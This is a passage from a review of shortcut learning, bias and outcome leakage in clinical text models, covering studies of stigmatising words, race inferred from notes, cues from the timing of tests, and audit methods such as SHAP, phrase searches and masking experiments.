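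A model's error rate can also fall without the model relying less on the cue. When given three examples, Llama reported drug use less often in all kinds of notes, but the gap between drinkers' notes and the rest narrowed only from 37.4 points to 36.6. Step-by-step reasoning narrowed it to 27.0. The three examples had a larger effect on the smoking gap, which fell from 31.4 points to 18.4. Adapting a model for medicine did not prevent reliance on the cue, since Med42 had the widest alcohol gap of all.

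The study measured only false positives. A prompt that made a model answer "none" more readily would score well even if the model then missed real drug use. The models are from 2024, so the false-positive rates are probably out of date.

Error rates also differed between men and women. In drinkers' notes, Llama-70B without examples wrongly reported drug use for 71.2% of men and 53.7% of women. The fine-tuned Llama-8B had a similar gap (36.5% and 22.0%), but Qwen made the error more often for women (68.3%) than for men (60.6%). Sakib and colleagues conclude that the models use gender as a cue. But they did not change the gender in any note, so men's notes may have contained other misleading details. Judging by the percentages, this group contained only 104 men and 41 women, too few to be confident about differences of this size.

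### Unflattering words and predictions of death

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Echoes of Biases*, studied words that can stigmatise patients, such as "noncompliant", "refused", "abuser" and "combative". They trained a neural network to predict death from MIMIC-III notes, excluding discharge summaries. About 21% of the notes contained at least one word from their list. The share was slightly higher for Black patients (24.2%) than for White patients (22.4%).

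Deleting these words from the test notes slightly raised the share of deaths the network caught, from 57.3% to 58.3% among notes that contained them. Deleting the same number of random words left it almost unchanged. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the words are noise. In their main example, which is less convincing, a patient fell down some steps, lost consciousness and was "very combative" on waking. Deleting "combative" raised the predicted risk of death from 48% to 60%, which the researchers count as an improvement because the patient died. But a patient who fights the staff is awake and moving, which could be a real sign of lower risk. Some words on the list also have neutral uses in intensive care, where "compliance" can mean how easily the lungs stretch.

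Adding a sentence about race had a larger effect. The network identified 46.3% of deaths from the original notes, 46.0% after the team added "Pt is a Caucasian" to every note, and 40.6% after they added "Pt is an African American". When the sentence also mentioned a history of drug abuse, the figures were 41.4% and 36.6%. The illness described in each note was the same, so the added words caused the drops.

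The team also retrained the network without the listed words. With notes from the first 24 hours, this almost closed a three-point gap in F1 score between White and Black patients but did not improve overall F1. When the team deleted the words only from notes by clinicians who shared many patients with colleagues, F1 for Black patients rose from 63.7% to 68.7%, well above the result of deleting the words everywhere. Liu and colleagues think that these clinicians use such words less informatively. Chance differences between training runs could also produce this pattern, so the retraining results are weaker evidence than the results of adding sentences.

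### Race in notes that do not mention it

Models can predict a patient's race from clinical notes even after explicit mentions of race are deleted. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) collected nursing notes for about 28,000 patients from MIMIC-III and 30,000 from Columbia University's hospital in New York. They removed terms such as "African-American" and "Caucasian", as well as neighbourhood names in the Columbia notes, and trained models to tell Black patients from White ones. The best model had an AUROC of 0.83 on the MIMIC-III notes and 0.78 on the Columbia notes. An earlier attempt by Boag and colleagues reached 0.62, but it grouped all non-White patients together.

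Some of the words that predicted race were medical: "sickle" and "asthma" pointed to Black patients, who have these conditions more often. Other words reflected what nurses noticed or chose to write. "Reddened", "bruising" and "pale" pointed to White patients, and Adam and colleagues worry that staff may be missing skin injuries on darker skin. Among married women in the Boston data, 64% of White patients had notes that mentioned a husband, compared with 50% of Black patients. Removing the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered the AUROC only to 0.73, so the information about race is spread across much of the vocabulary.

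Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess the race of ten patients from redacted notes. The physicians were right 54% of the time and described about three quarters of their answers as complete guesses. The paper's comparison of physicians with models is unfair, because the model would have scored about 50% on the same ten notes. The researchers had chosen four that it classified correctly, four that it got wrong and two on which it was unsure. The best models also had all of a patient's nursing notes. The survey does show that a doctor checking single notes would be unlikely to notice that a model was using race.

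The team tested whether such traces could affect care in a simulation with real notes and invented treatment decisions. They gave an imaginary condition that called for treatment to a random half of 2,014 Black and 2,014 White patients. They then assigned the treatment unequally, for instance to 80% of White patients with the condition and 70% of Black patients with it. A model trained on the redacted notes and the presence of the condition recommended treatment about 3 percentage points less often for Black patients. When the built-in difference was 30 points, the gap in recommendations was nearly 10 points.

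Because the condition and the treatment were invented, nothing in the notes except traces of race could explain these gaps. The experiment does not show how often real models behave this way. However, the traces of race were present in both cities, so a model using them might perform consistently at a new hospital and still pass on unequal treatment.

### Editing the description of the patient

The race study shows that the information is available to a model, but not that models trained to predict outcomes use it. Van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021), in *What Do You See in this Patient?*, tested this directly on 9,829 MIMIC-III admission notes. They changed only the patient's gender, age or ethnicity in every note and compared the average predictions of three BERT-type models. They did not score the altered notes against real outcomes, because nobody knows what would have happened to a patient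 who differed only in that respect.

The models ranked patients by their risk of dying in hospital almost equally well, with AUROCs between 0.826 and 0.843. The table shows the average risk of death each model predicted, in per cent.

| Description in every note | PubMedBERT | CORe | BioBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 33.5 | 23.9 | 11.9 |
| Male | 33.3 | 24.5 | 12.1 |
| Transgender | 32.6 | 22.9 | 11.7 |
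| No ethnicity mentioned | 33.3 | 24.3 | 12.0 |
| White | 32.9 | 23.5 | 11.9 |
| African American | 32.9 | 23.9 | 11.6 |
| Hispanic | 33.1 | 23.7 | 11.8 |
| Asian | 33.0 | 23.8 | 11.8 |

All three models predicted a lower risk for transgender patients than for female or male patients. The training data contained only seven transgender patients, and van Aken and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate them with youth because most of the seven were young. An older transgender patient could then receive too low a risk. The average changes are small, at most 1.6 points, but an average can hide larger changes for individual patients. The sentence about race that Liu and colleagues added had a more visible effect, partly because they counted the patients who crossed a 50% threshold, and a small shift can push patients who are already close to the threshold across it.

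Predictions vary much more between models than between descriptions. The three models' average predictions for the same patients range from about 12% to 33%, so at most one of the models can be well calibrated.

The models also handled age poorly. BioBERT's predictions of death hardly changed with age until the note described the patient as over 90. CORe's predictions followed the training data, including its chance peaks and dips from one year of age to the next. When predicting diagnoses, the models gave a higher risk of irregular heart rhythm at 73 than at 74, because they had learned a separate association for each number instead of treating age as a scale. These models had the same architecture and fine-tuning data, and differed only in their pretraining text. Models with similar AUROCs may therefore rely on different information.

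### What the timing of tests and notes reveals

Staff behaviour can predict an outcome even without any text. The main evidence comes from structured data, meaning coded entries such as test orders and charges. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and 272 kinds of laboratory test. They compared how well a test's result and its timing predicted whether a patient was still alive three years later.

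The timing of a white blood cell count could predict survival better than its result. Of patients with a normal count from a test at 4 a.m., 85.4% were alive three years later, compared with 93.0% of those with a low count and 91.4% of those with a high count at 4 p.m. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so a test at that hour reflects their concern, whatever the result. Survival was also lower among patients with a normal count less than a day after a previous test (78.9%) than among those with an abnormal count after a gap of at least a year.

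Agniel and colleagues then fitted separate models to the test results and to their timing (the hour, the weekday and the interval since the last test). Timing predicted survival better than results did for 118 of the 174 tests where either helped. Having had a test, whatever the result, was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. Most tests were linked to a higher risk of death, but 22 were linked to a lower one, including cholesterol tests that doctors order at routine check-ups. These proportions would not apply to intensive care, because the data include outpatients as well as inpatients and the researchers deliberately kept the models simple.

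The amount of data in a record also indicates how ill the patient is. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) used structured data on 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients whom anaesthetists rated as severely ill had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those rated healthy. Researchers who exclude patients with sparse records therefore tend to exclude the healthiest.

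*Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) reports that nurses in the MIMIC-III data wrote 31.6% of their notes at night. Night notes were about a third longer than day notes, and 24.6% of them described an acute change in the patient, compared with 8.3% of day notes. Night notes therefore account for more than half of the notes about acute changes. A model could use a note's hour or length as a rough sign of an acute change without using its content.

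A physician's workload can affect the wording of their notes. *A machine learning model using clinical notes to identify physician fatigue* (2025) describes a model, trained on notes from 129,228 emergency visits, that could identify notes by physicians who had worked on at least five of the previous seven days. A model meant to predict patients' outcomes could pick up the same differences in wording, and its predictions would then depend partly on the physician's state.

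Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well a model can predict outcomes from such behaviour by training it on first-day billing charges, which are also structured data. Their model had an AUROC of 0.89 for death in hospital, as reported earlier, 0.71 for readmission within 30 days and 0.82 for a long stay. The published benchmark, built on full records, scored 0.77 for readmission and 0.86 for a long stay.

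In a second experiment, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues compared this general model with one trained only on heart-attack patients. The specialised model made better predictions for new heart-attack patients, although heart attacks made up less than 1% of the admissions available to the general model. They suggest that the same action can mean different things for different patients. For example, a second troponin test is routine after a heart attack, but might mean that clinicians have a new concern about a patient who came in with a broken hip.

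### When a cue stops working

A model can safely use clinicians' habits if those habits keep the same relationship with the outcome and staff behaviour is a fair guide for the prediction's purpose. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues consider such models useful for planning staff and beds. Agniel and colleagues argue that the timing of tests is a useful signal if analysts model it explicitly, for instance to estimate how ill patients were from insurance records that lack test results. The earlier dispute over clinicians' judgement applies to warnings about individual patients.

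The link between a test's timing and a patient's risk can change when a hospital changes its routines. Agniel and colleagues caution that a model like theirs might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied, and would need updating as care changes. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review, describes how hospitals collect blood in the early morning so that results are ready for the ward round three or four hours later. If a hospital moved this collection to 4 a.m., a test at that hour would no longer suggest that a doctor was worried. A model trained under the old routine would overestimate the risk of every patient on the morning list.

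Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) ran a controlled test of a similar change in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*. They used the dataset from which Sakib and colleagues took their notes, which combines social histories of chronic-pain patients at the University of Washington with those of MIMIC-III patients in Boston. Drug abuse appears in 41.1% of the Washington notes and 19.8% of the Boston notes, probably because of how researchers selected them. Ding's team trained classifiers on samples in which these rates were 50% and 20%.

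If the classifier can recognise the hospital from the writing, it can use those two rates as a starting point. The difference on the log-odds scale is

$$\operatorname{logit} 0.5 - \operatorname{logit} 0.2 = \ln 4 \approx 1.39 ,$$

so the odds of drug abuse are four times as high for a Washington note as for a Boston note with the same evidence. For instance, evidence that justifies a probability of 30% in a Boston note would justify 63% in a Washington one. That is correct for the training sample, but if the two hospitals later have equal rates, the adjustment becomes an error.

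Ding and colleagues then varied the rate of positive notes at each hospital in the test set while holding the overall rate fixed. The ordinary word-based classifier got worse as more of the positive notes came from Boston, and its area under the precision-recall curve ranged from 0.95 down to 0.87 across the tests. A version trained to allow for the hospital stayed between 0.90 and 0.94 on the same notes, which suggests that the drop came from the hospital cue rather than just from harder notes. But the ordinary classifier scored 0.01 to 0.02 higher than that version when the difference between the hospitals grew in the original direction. The losses were modest, perhaps because these notes usually state whether the patient uses drugs. A model predicting death has weaker evidence in the text and might rely more on the hospital cue.

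Templates can change the meaning of a phrase within a single hospital. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) analysed the records of 1,000 patients and found that template text made up, on average, 16% of a progress note and 79% of a note in the emergency department category "ED Notes". Another 37% of the average progress note was copied forward from earlier notes. A single edit to a template can therefore change a large share of a model's input at once.

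Suppose doctors write "treatment escalation plan" only for patients who are deteriorating, and a model learns to treat the phrase as a sign of danger. If the hospital then adds the phrase to its standard template as a heading, it will appear in every new patient's notes, and the model's predicted risks will rise across the hospital even though patients are no sicker. In Lau and colleagues' London data, staff did use the phrase as a heading, and it was only a weak sign of danger. None of these experiments followed a model through a real template change, so the size of the effect is unknown.

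Using a model can change the clinicians' habits it depends on. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who sees an unexpectedly high risk score and orders extra tests to find the reason. Those orders enter the record, and the model has learned to treat extra tests as a sign of the doctor's own suspicion, even though its score prompted them.

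## How leakage and shortcuts are detected

Researchers found most known shortcuts because they already suspected a particular cue, such as a patient's drinking or the hour of a blood test. Someone auditing a new model usually doesn't know which cue to suspect, but can check when each piece of text became available, which wording correlates with the outcome, and whether the model's predictions depend on that wording. These checks can't establish whether a cue is legitimate, because that depends on what the model is for.

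### Tracing storage times

To check for temporal leakage, an auditor lists every kind of input and finds out what its timestamp means, which often requires asking the people who extracted the data. The auditor then picks a prediction time, rebuilds the record from what the system had stored by then, and compares it with what the model received. Anything the model received that the rebuilt record lacks counts as leakage. Ramadan and colleagues also recommend relying on storage time.

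*Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* describes several ways timestamps can mislead. Many entries falling exactly on the hour suggest that the software filled in a scheduled time. In one example, a nurse does a task at 9:12 and records it at 11:31, but the extracted time is 8:00. Other timestamps show only when an entry was last changed. If the real time is unknown, the guide suggests dating the entry to the end of the shift or day, which loses some information but avoids a leak. The guide covers only coded data, but the same recording habits probably affect notes. MIMIC-III gives a date but no chart time or storage time for reports on heart scans and ECGs, so an auditor can only date them to the end of the day or leave them out.

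The guide also recommends a replay test. The auditor runs the data-preparation code on a completed admission, then runs it again while adding the data step by step up to each prediction time. If the two runs produce different model inputs, the code is using future data. The test relies on the recorded timestamps, so it cannot detect incorrect ones.

Finding wrong timestamps requires comparing the extracted data with the hospital's own record. In *Hospital acquired pressure injury prediction in surgical critical care patients*, a critical-care nurse did this for 30 randomly chosen patients, half of whom had a pressure injury. The team chose 30 because an earlier project had needed up to 10 cases to reveal some inconsistencies. A random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one patient with an error that affects 10% of patients, but only a 45% chance if the error affects 2%.

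Patient identifiers can leak the label even when timing is not a problem. Lasko and colleagues describe a dataset in which researchers collect mostly positive cases from some sources and mostly negative cases from others, and number the patients source by source. A model can then predict the label from the patient number. Checking the list of inputs for identifiers catches this leak.

Storage times also don't show how old the content of a note is. Martin-Loeches and Cai cite an audit in which 92.7% of trainee doctors' progress notes contained copied text, and they recommend measuring how similar successive notes are. Tracing also doesn't flag any decision that staff recorded promptly, including the one from the 78-year-old man's family meeting.

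### Searching for outcome phrases

Clinicians can help find such decisions by listing phrases that reveal the outcome. The auditor then searches the notes in the observation window for each phrase and counts how many patients who died, and how many who survived, have at least one note containing it.

In the invented example used earlier, "comfort measures only" appeared in the notes of 60 of the 100 patients who died and 9 of the 900 survivors. The odds of death are about 150 times as high with the phrase as without it. The auditor should then read a sample of the matches, because a simple search also counts "family declined comfort measures only" and headings that staff leave in every note.

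Searching notes for a list of phrases misses misspellings, unlisted abbreviations and indirect wording such as "awaiting daughter's arrival". *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* points out that documentation habits vary between clinicians and hospitals, so a list that works in one hospital may miss a lot in another. A strong link between a phrase and death shows that a model could use the phrase, but not that it does.

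### Plotting the score against time

If a model can run repeatedly, an auditor can run it at regular intervals on the notes available at each point and plot the AUROC against the time left before death or discharge. The plot shows how much of the performance comes from the last hours. A steep late rise is a warning sign, but Pardo and colleagues found that it can also occur in a model that uses only coded data and no notes.

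Aligning patients by the time of the first recorded decision, instead of the time of death, makes the plot easier to interpret. The 78-year-old man's predicted risk was 97% at 3 p.m., an hour after the family meeting. If it had been 95% at 1 p.m., the prediction already reflected how ill he was. If it had been 40%, the note about the meeting would be the most likely reason for the increase, though a sudden collapse at 2 p.m. could also explain it.

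An auditor testing an early-warning model can choose to score only the predictions made before clinicians recognised the problem, as in the tests of Epic's sepsis model. The result depends on which recorded event marks that moment. Staff may write down a suspicion early, but they do so inconsistently. Test orders have clearer times but may be part of routine screening. Treatment usually starts later, and some diagnoses follow a fixed schedule, so they may be recorded days after the first concern. Yang and colleagues therefore advise repeating the analysis with other plausible events.

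Leaving out the last 24 or 48 hours of notes is a cruder version of the same test. Martin-Loeches and Cai treat the resulting drop in performance only as a bound on how much outcome language in those hours contributed. They consider it more specific to audit individual notes and remove only the content about decisions.

### Removing patients or removing words

Another test leaves out every patient whose notes contain a listed phrase and recalculates the AUROC for the rest. In the invented example, the AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.75, but only 40 deaths remain, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.66 to 0.84. The excluded patients are also likely to be the sickest and the easiest to rank, so the AUROC could fall even if the model did not use the phrase. Repeating the comparison with a model that does not read notes helps show how much of the fall comes from the change in patients.

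The auditor can also check whether the model gives high risks to survivors whose notes contain the phrase much more often than to other survivors. If it does, it relies either on the phrase or on something correlated with it. Few survivors have such notes when the phrase strongly predicts death; the invented example has nine.

Editing the notes tests more directly whether the model relies on a phrase. The auditor deletes "comfort measures only", or replaces it with "full code", leaves everything else unchanged and runs the model again. For comparison, the auditor also deletes the same number of random words, as Liu and colleagues did when they tested stigmatising words. If editing the phrase changes the predicted risk by a large amount and the random deletions don't, the model uses the phrase.

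A small change in the model's output proves less, because the rest of the note may still describe a morphine drip and a family at the bedside. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* warns that a language model may infer hidden words from their context. Swaps can also create notes unlike any in the training data, such as one that describes a patient as full code when staff have just removed his ventilator so that he can die peacefully. The model's output for such a note may be a poor guide to how it handles real ones.

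### An audit of counselling narratives

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined a search with a masking test in *Note2Narr*. They used a language model to turn counsellors' notes on 224 students at a Chinese university into 981 synthetic counselling dialogues. They then trained simple text classifiers to predict 19 labels, each combining a diagnosis with its severity or stage.

First, they searched the dialogues for label codes, label field names and complete label strings, and found none. No student appeared in both the training and the test set. Next, they searched for explicit label wording, defined as a severity term within eight characters of a matching diagnosis, as in "moderate depression". They found it in the records of 14 of the 224 students (6.25%). Diagnostic phrases such as "diagnosed with" or "the scale suggests" appeared in the records of 47 students (21%).

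When Chen and colleagues masked disease names, severity terms and diagnostic formulations, the classifiers' performance barely changed. The best classifier's AUROC, averaged over the labels, fell from 0.739 to 0.738. Across the four classifiers, the area under the precision-recall curve changed by at most 0.005. The researchers conclude that explicit diagnostic wording was not the only source of the classifiers' performance.

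That conclusion is reasonable but narrow. The test set had only 45 students, and about three of them would have had explicit label wording, so masking could not have changed the averages much. More importantly, the system generated the dialogues to fit the diagnoses. One component invented experiences consistent with the diagnosis, and another checked whether each exchange matched the student's label. Symptoms in the dialogue could therefore reveal the label even with every diagnostic term masked, and real counselling sessions might not reveal it as clearly.

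The team also shuffled the labels among the training students 200 times and retrained the best classifier each time. The shuffled runs had an average AUROC of 0.509, and none reached 0.739. This shows that the link between text and labels was not due to chance, but it doesn't test for leakage, because a classifier that relied on leaked labels would also beat the shuffled runs.

### Ranking words with SHAP

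Searching and masking work only for cues that someone has thought of. Attribution methods can suggest new ones. The auditor scores how much each word contributed to the predictions for many patients, ranks the words, and asks clinicians to review the highest-ranked ones.

SHAP, the most common method in this literature, gives each word a share of the difference between the prediction for the full text and the prediction with every word hidden. It calculates the shares using an idea from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together.

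A hypothetical model reads the sentence "Hypotensive overnight, now CMO", which means that the patient had low blood pressure overnight and is now receiving comfort measures only. Only two of those words affect the model's output.

| Words the model receives | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|
| Neither word | 10% |
| "Hypotensive" only | 20% |
| "CMO" only | 70% |
| Both words | 76% |

If "hypotensive" comes first, it adds 10 percentage points and "CMO" then adds 56. In the other order, "CMO" adds 60 and "hypotensive" adds 6. SHAP averages the two orders, giving "hypotensive" 8 points and "CMO" 58, which sum to the full difference of 66 points.

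For a text with a set $N$ of $n$ words, the value of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $v(S)$ is the prediction when the model receives only the words in $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those words come before word $i$. A text of 512 tokens has $2^{512}$ possible subsets, far too many to test, so the software estimates the values from a sample.

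SHAP can detect a simple shortcut. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024), researchers planted words in Yelp reviews to correlate with particular ratings. In a sample of 100 test reviews, single planted words had larger SHAP values than other words, and the values shrank as the researchers weakened the correlation. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing* reports that in hospital notes, "discharge" and "dc" were among the words that contributed most to predictions of next-day discharge, even after filtering by timestamp. The team used this ranking to choose which words to mask.

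A high SHAP value shows that a model uses a word, but not that using it is a mistake. The calculation uses only the model's outputs, so it doesn't account for when or why staff wrote the word, or what the hospital wants to predict. For example, "CMO" is useful evidence in a model for planning beds but not in one for early warning, yet it would have the same 58 points in both.

*Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) describes a film review classifier that gave large positive weights to "enjoyable", "masterpiece", "animated" and "spielberg", though only the first two express approval. This is easy to see in film reviews, but judging clinical words takes expertise and the surrounding sentence. Martin-Loeches and Cai point out that "patient comfortable" may refer to end-of-life care. Reviewers therefore need to see examples of each word in the original notes,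 with the time each note was written.

### How correlated words hide one another

A model may rely on a word even if its SHAP value is low, because SHAP divides the effect of redundant words between them. Suppose a note says "Now CMO, hospice consulted", and a model with a starting risk of 10% predicts 70% from either "CMO" or "hospice" alone and 72% from both. Whichever word is added first raises the prediction by 60 points and the other raises it by 2, so each has a SHAP value of 31, the average. Deleting only one word lowers the prediction by 2 points, which could lead an auditor to conclude that the model hardly uses it, but deleting both lowers it by 62.

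If ten interchangeable phrases shared those 62 points, each would have about 6, fewer than "hypotensive" had in the first example. A reviewer working down the ranking might stop before reaching any of them. Adding up the values of phrases with the same meaning, and deleting those phrases together, reduces this problem.

Leakage can also be harder to detect when words are correlated. If "CMO" and "hospice" nearly always occur together, a model may learn to use only "CMO", so "hospice" appears to have little effect on its predictions. If someone then masks "CMO" and retrains the model, it can learn to use "hospice" instead.

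Averaging a word's value over all patients can hide a rare cue. If "CMO" has a value of 58 points but appears in only 5% of patients' notes, its average is 2.9. A word with a value of 8 points that appears in half of patients' notes averages 4 and ranks higher. Ranking words by their average among the patients whose notes contain them avoids this, although the values for very rare words will be unreliable.

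### Explanations written by a language model

A language model can write a readable explanation of a prediction, but the explanation may not describe what the prediction model used. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, tested this with a mortality model that used coded data from the first day in intensive care, not notes. A small language model explained the predictions for 38 patients, using either a single prompt or four steps that included applying clinical guidelines.

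The team screened the explanations for a list of outcome words, such as "survived", "expired" and "actual outcome". They flagged one of the 38 single-prompt explanations and none of the 38 four-step ones. A difference of one explanation is no evidence that the four-step method is safer. The list also included "survival", which would flag a harmless sentence about a patient's chances of survival.

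This kind of screen can stop an explanation from revealing the outcome, but it does not test whether the mortality model itself relied on leaked information. The explanations would not have helped much with that, because among the 14 patients with SHAP data, only half of the single-prompt explanations mentioned any of the three inputs with the largest SHAP values.

### UNMASK: automating the search

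*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both the search for possible shortcuts and the test of whether a classifier relies on them. Its main experiments used sentence pairs, online comments and film reviews, and none of its data are clinical.

A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that should not matter to the task. It writes each pattern as short code that returns true or false for any text, for example by checking whether a sentence contains "never" or "not". The software removes duplicates and faulty code, then tests whether each pattern is associated with a label. A pattern has to pass this test in one part of the data and again in another. For the sentence pairs, the software reduced 625 proposals to 172 distinct patterns and selected 10 of them.

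A correlation between a pattern and a label doesn't show that a classifier uses the pattern, so UNMASK runs two more tests. The first takes examples that have the pattern but not its usual label, and checks whether the classifier predicts that label more often than it does without the pattern. In the second, a language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and another language model checks the result. If the classifier's probability for the usual label falls clearly after the rewriting, UNMASK counts the pattern as one the classifier uses.

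| Data | Classifier | Patterns tested by rewriting | Patterns it used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (does the first imply or contradict the second?) | BERT | 10 | 9 |
| Sentence pairs | RoBERTa, a related model | 10 | 6 |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | BERT and RoBERTa | 10 | 10 |
| Film reviews from IMDB | BERT | 8 | 0 |
| Short film-review sentences | BERT | 5 | 0 |

The results for sentence pairs match shortcuts that earlier researchers had found by hand. For example, when the two sentences shared more than two words, classifiers tended to predict that the first implied the second. Removing the overlap lowered the probability of that prediction by 15 percentage points on average. The two classifiers had the same training data but used different patterns, so an auditor has to test each model as well as the dataset.

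Ravuru and Srivastava note that neither classifier used the pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, and take this as evidence that a strong correlation need not affect a model. The example is weak because removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, almost as much as removing negation words (7.9 points), which passed the test. The pattern may have failed because it appeared in only 1% of the examples with its label, which may be too few to test.

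Looking for patterns instead of single words helped with the online comments. The ten words most strongly linked to toxicity were all insults, and none named a social group. But six of UNMASK's ten patterns included terms for groups, such as religions or races, which a classifier should not treat as signs of toxicity. Using UNMASK's patterns to balance the training examples raised BERT's accuracy on its worst-performing group of comments from 59.0% to 71.8%.

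UNMASK can't determine which patterns are legitimate either. In the online comments, the pattern with the largest effect was the presence of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are fairly good evidence that a comment is toxic.

The film-review results suggest a more serious limit to using UNMASK on clinical notes. Words such as "terrible" and "brilliant" were strongly associated with the ratings, yet removing them changed the average prediction by less than one percentage point. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the correct result, because the classifier should detect sentiment. The rewritten reviews probably expressed the same opinion in other words. If software replaced "comfort measures only" with "we will now focus on keeping him comfortable", a capable model would still predict death. UNMASK might then classify the phrase as harmless, even though the new sentence leaks the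 same information. Auditing a mortality model therefore requires edits that remove any statement of the decision to give only comfort care.

UNMASK also finds only patterns that code can express as true or false. It would be easy to write a test for notes longer than 1,400 words, but hard to write one for a gradual change in a doctor's tone.

### A worked audit

Suppose a hospital has a model that estimates, 48 hours after admission, each patient's risk of dying in hospital. The hospital wants it to alert doctors to patients whose outcome is still undecided. In this hypothetical example, the test set has 2,000 patients, 200 of whom die, and the developers report an AUROC of 0.91. The auditors choose the words and phrases to check using a separate group of patients, so that they don't tailor the audit to the test set.

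The investigators first check when each note was stored, because late notes would distort every later count. Some notes charted before hour 48 were stored after it. With those notes removed, the AUROC is 0.88. A nurse compares 30 patients' extracted notes with the live record and finds no further errors.

The auditors then search the notes for phrases about comfort care and the withdrawal of treatment. When they exclude patients whose notes contain these phrases, the AUROC falls again.

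| Patients tested | Deaths | Survivors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with late notes removed | 200 | 1,800 | 0.88 |
| Without patients who have a listed phrase | 150 | 1,782 | 0.85 |
| Also without patients whose notes mention a chaplain | 130 | 1,746 | 0.84 |

To find out whether the model uses the phrases, the auditors delete them from the notes of the 68 patients whose notes contain one. The average predicted risk falls from 78% to 49%, while deleting random words changes it by 1 point. They also run the model at earlier times for the same patients. The average risk is 46% an hour before the first phrase appears and 79% an hour after. The model therefore already rated many of these patients as high-risk before the decision was recorded, but the recorded decision accounts for much of the final score.

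The auditors leave the SHAP ranking until now because it takes the most time from clinicians. They apply it to patients whose notes contain no listed phrase, since "CMO" would otherwise dominate the ranking. Most of the top words, such as "lactate" and "pupils", describe illness, but "chaplain" also ranks high. A nurse explains that staff often call the chaplain when a family is gathering to say goodbye. The auditors add the word to their list and return to the search, which produces the last row of the table. Deleting "chaplain" alone lowers the average predicted risk of patients whose notes contain it by only 3 points, compared with 12 points when "family at bedside" and "daughter on her way" are also deleted.

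For early warning, 0.84 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.80 to 0.88) is a fairer estimate than 0.91. It may be slightly too low, because some patients saw a chaplain for other reasons and their outcome was still open. Finally, the auditors check which patients would trigger an alert. At the hospital's chosen threshold, the model flags 150 patients, and 60 of them (40%) already have a comfort-care or withdrawal phrase in their notes, so their doctors had probably already discussed ending life-prolonging treatment.

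## Experiments that mask outcome phrases before training

After an audit finds phrases that reveal the outcome, the obvious fix is to mask them and retrain the model. Cho, Sutari and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, tried this in two 2026 papers, *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (February) and *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (November). Both use retrospective records of elective spine surgery at one academic medical centre. The models had to predict whether a patient would go home the day after surgery, which happened in 438 of the 1,956 operations (22%).

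After masking, a model that used only notes ranked patients slightly worse and missed more discharges, but its predicted probabilities were closer to the outcomes. It is much less clear whether masking the phrases caused these changes.

### The procedure

The team first trained BioClinicalBERT, a BERT-type encoder adapted to clinical text, on unmasked notes. They used this model only to find influential words, ranking the words in the training notes by SHAP values, which score each word's contribution to a prediction. They masked a word only if it ranked near the top and was also on a list of discharge terms drawn up beforehand, such as "discharge", "dc", "home" and "tomorrow". Then they retrained the same model with the same settings on the masked notes.

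Requiring both conditions protects words that describe the patient's health, but it also means that SHAP can only shorten the list. If a nurse wrote "husband will collect her in the morning", those unlisted words would stay in the note however highly they ranked. A listed word can also go unmasked if SHAP splits the credit for a prediction among several similar words and gives each a low value.

The November paper gives the example "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled". The procedure replaces "tomorrow" with a blank token and leaves the other words unchanged, including "home", which is on the list but presumably had too low a SHAP value to be masked. The remaining words still show that the surgeon expects the patient to leave soon and that pain is the only obstacle. The missing word is also easy to predict, and BioClinicalBERT was pretrained to predict masked words. Cho and colleagues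 concede that masking reduces leakage but does not eliminate it.

### Results with notes alone

The table shows the November results, with a model that used only structured data for comparison. LightGBM, like XGBoost, builds decision trees in sequence.

| Model | Input | AUROC | Precision | Recall | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioClinicalBERT | Original notes | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.093 |
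| BioClinicalBERT | Masked training notes | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.071 |
| LightGBM | Structured data | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.042 |

The test set in the February paper had 392 patients, 88 of whom went home the next day. If the November test set was the same, the retrained model found about 50 of the 88 instead of 60, and its false alarms fell from about 38 to 26. Neither paper gives confidence intervals. With 88 discharges, an AUROC of 0.88 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.83 to 0.93, so a drop of 0.03 could be due to chance. However, comparing two models on the same patients is more precise than that interval suggests.

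The drop also doesn't measure how much the masked words had contributed, because the team masked only the training notes. Training and test notes can each be original or masked, and each of the four combinations measures something different.

| Training notes | Test notes | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Performance with the words available throughout |
| Original | Masked | How much a trained model depends on the words |
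| Masked | Original | How a model that never learned from the words performs on notes as staff write them |
| Masked | Masked | How well the remaining text predicts the outcome |

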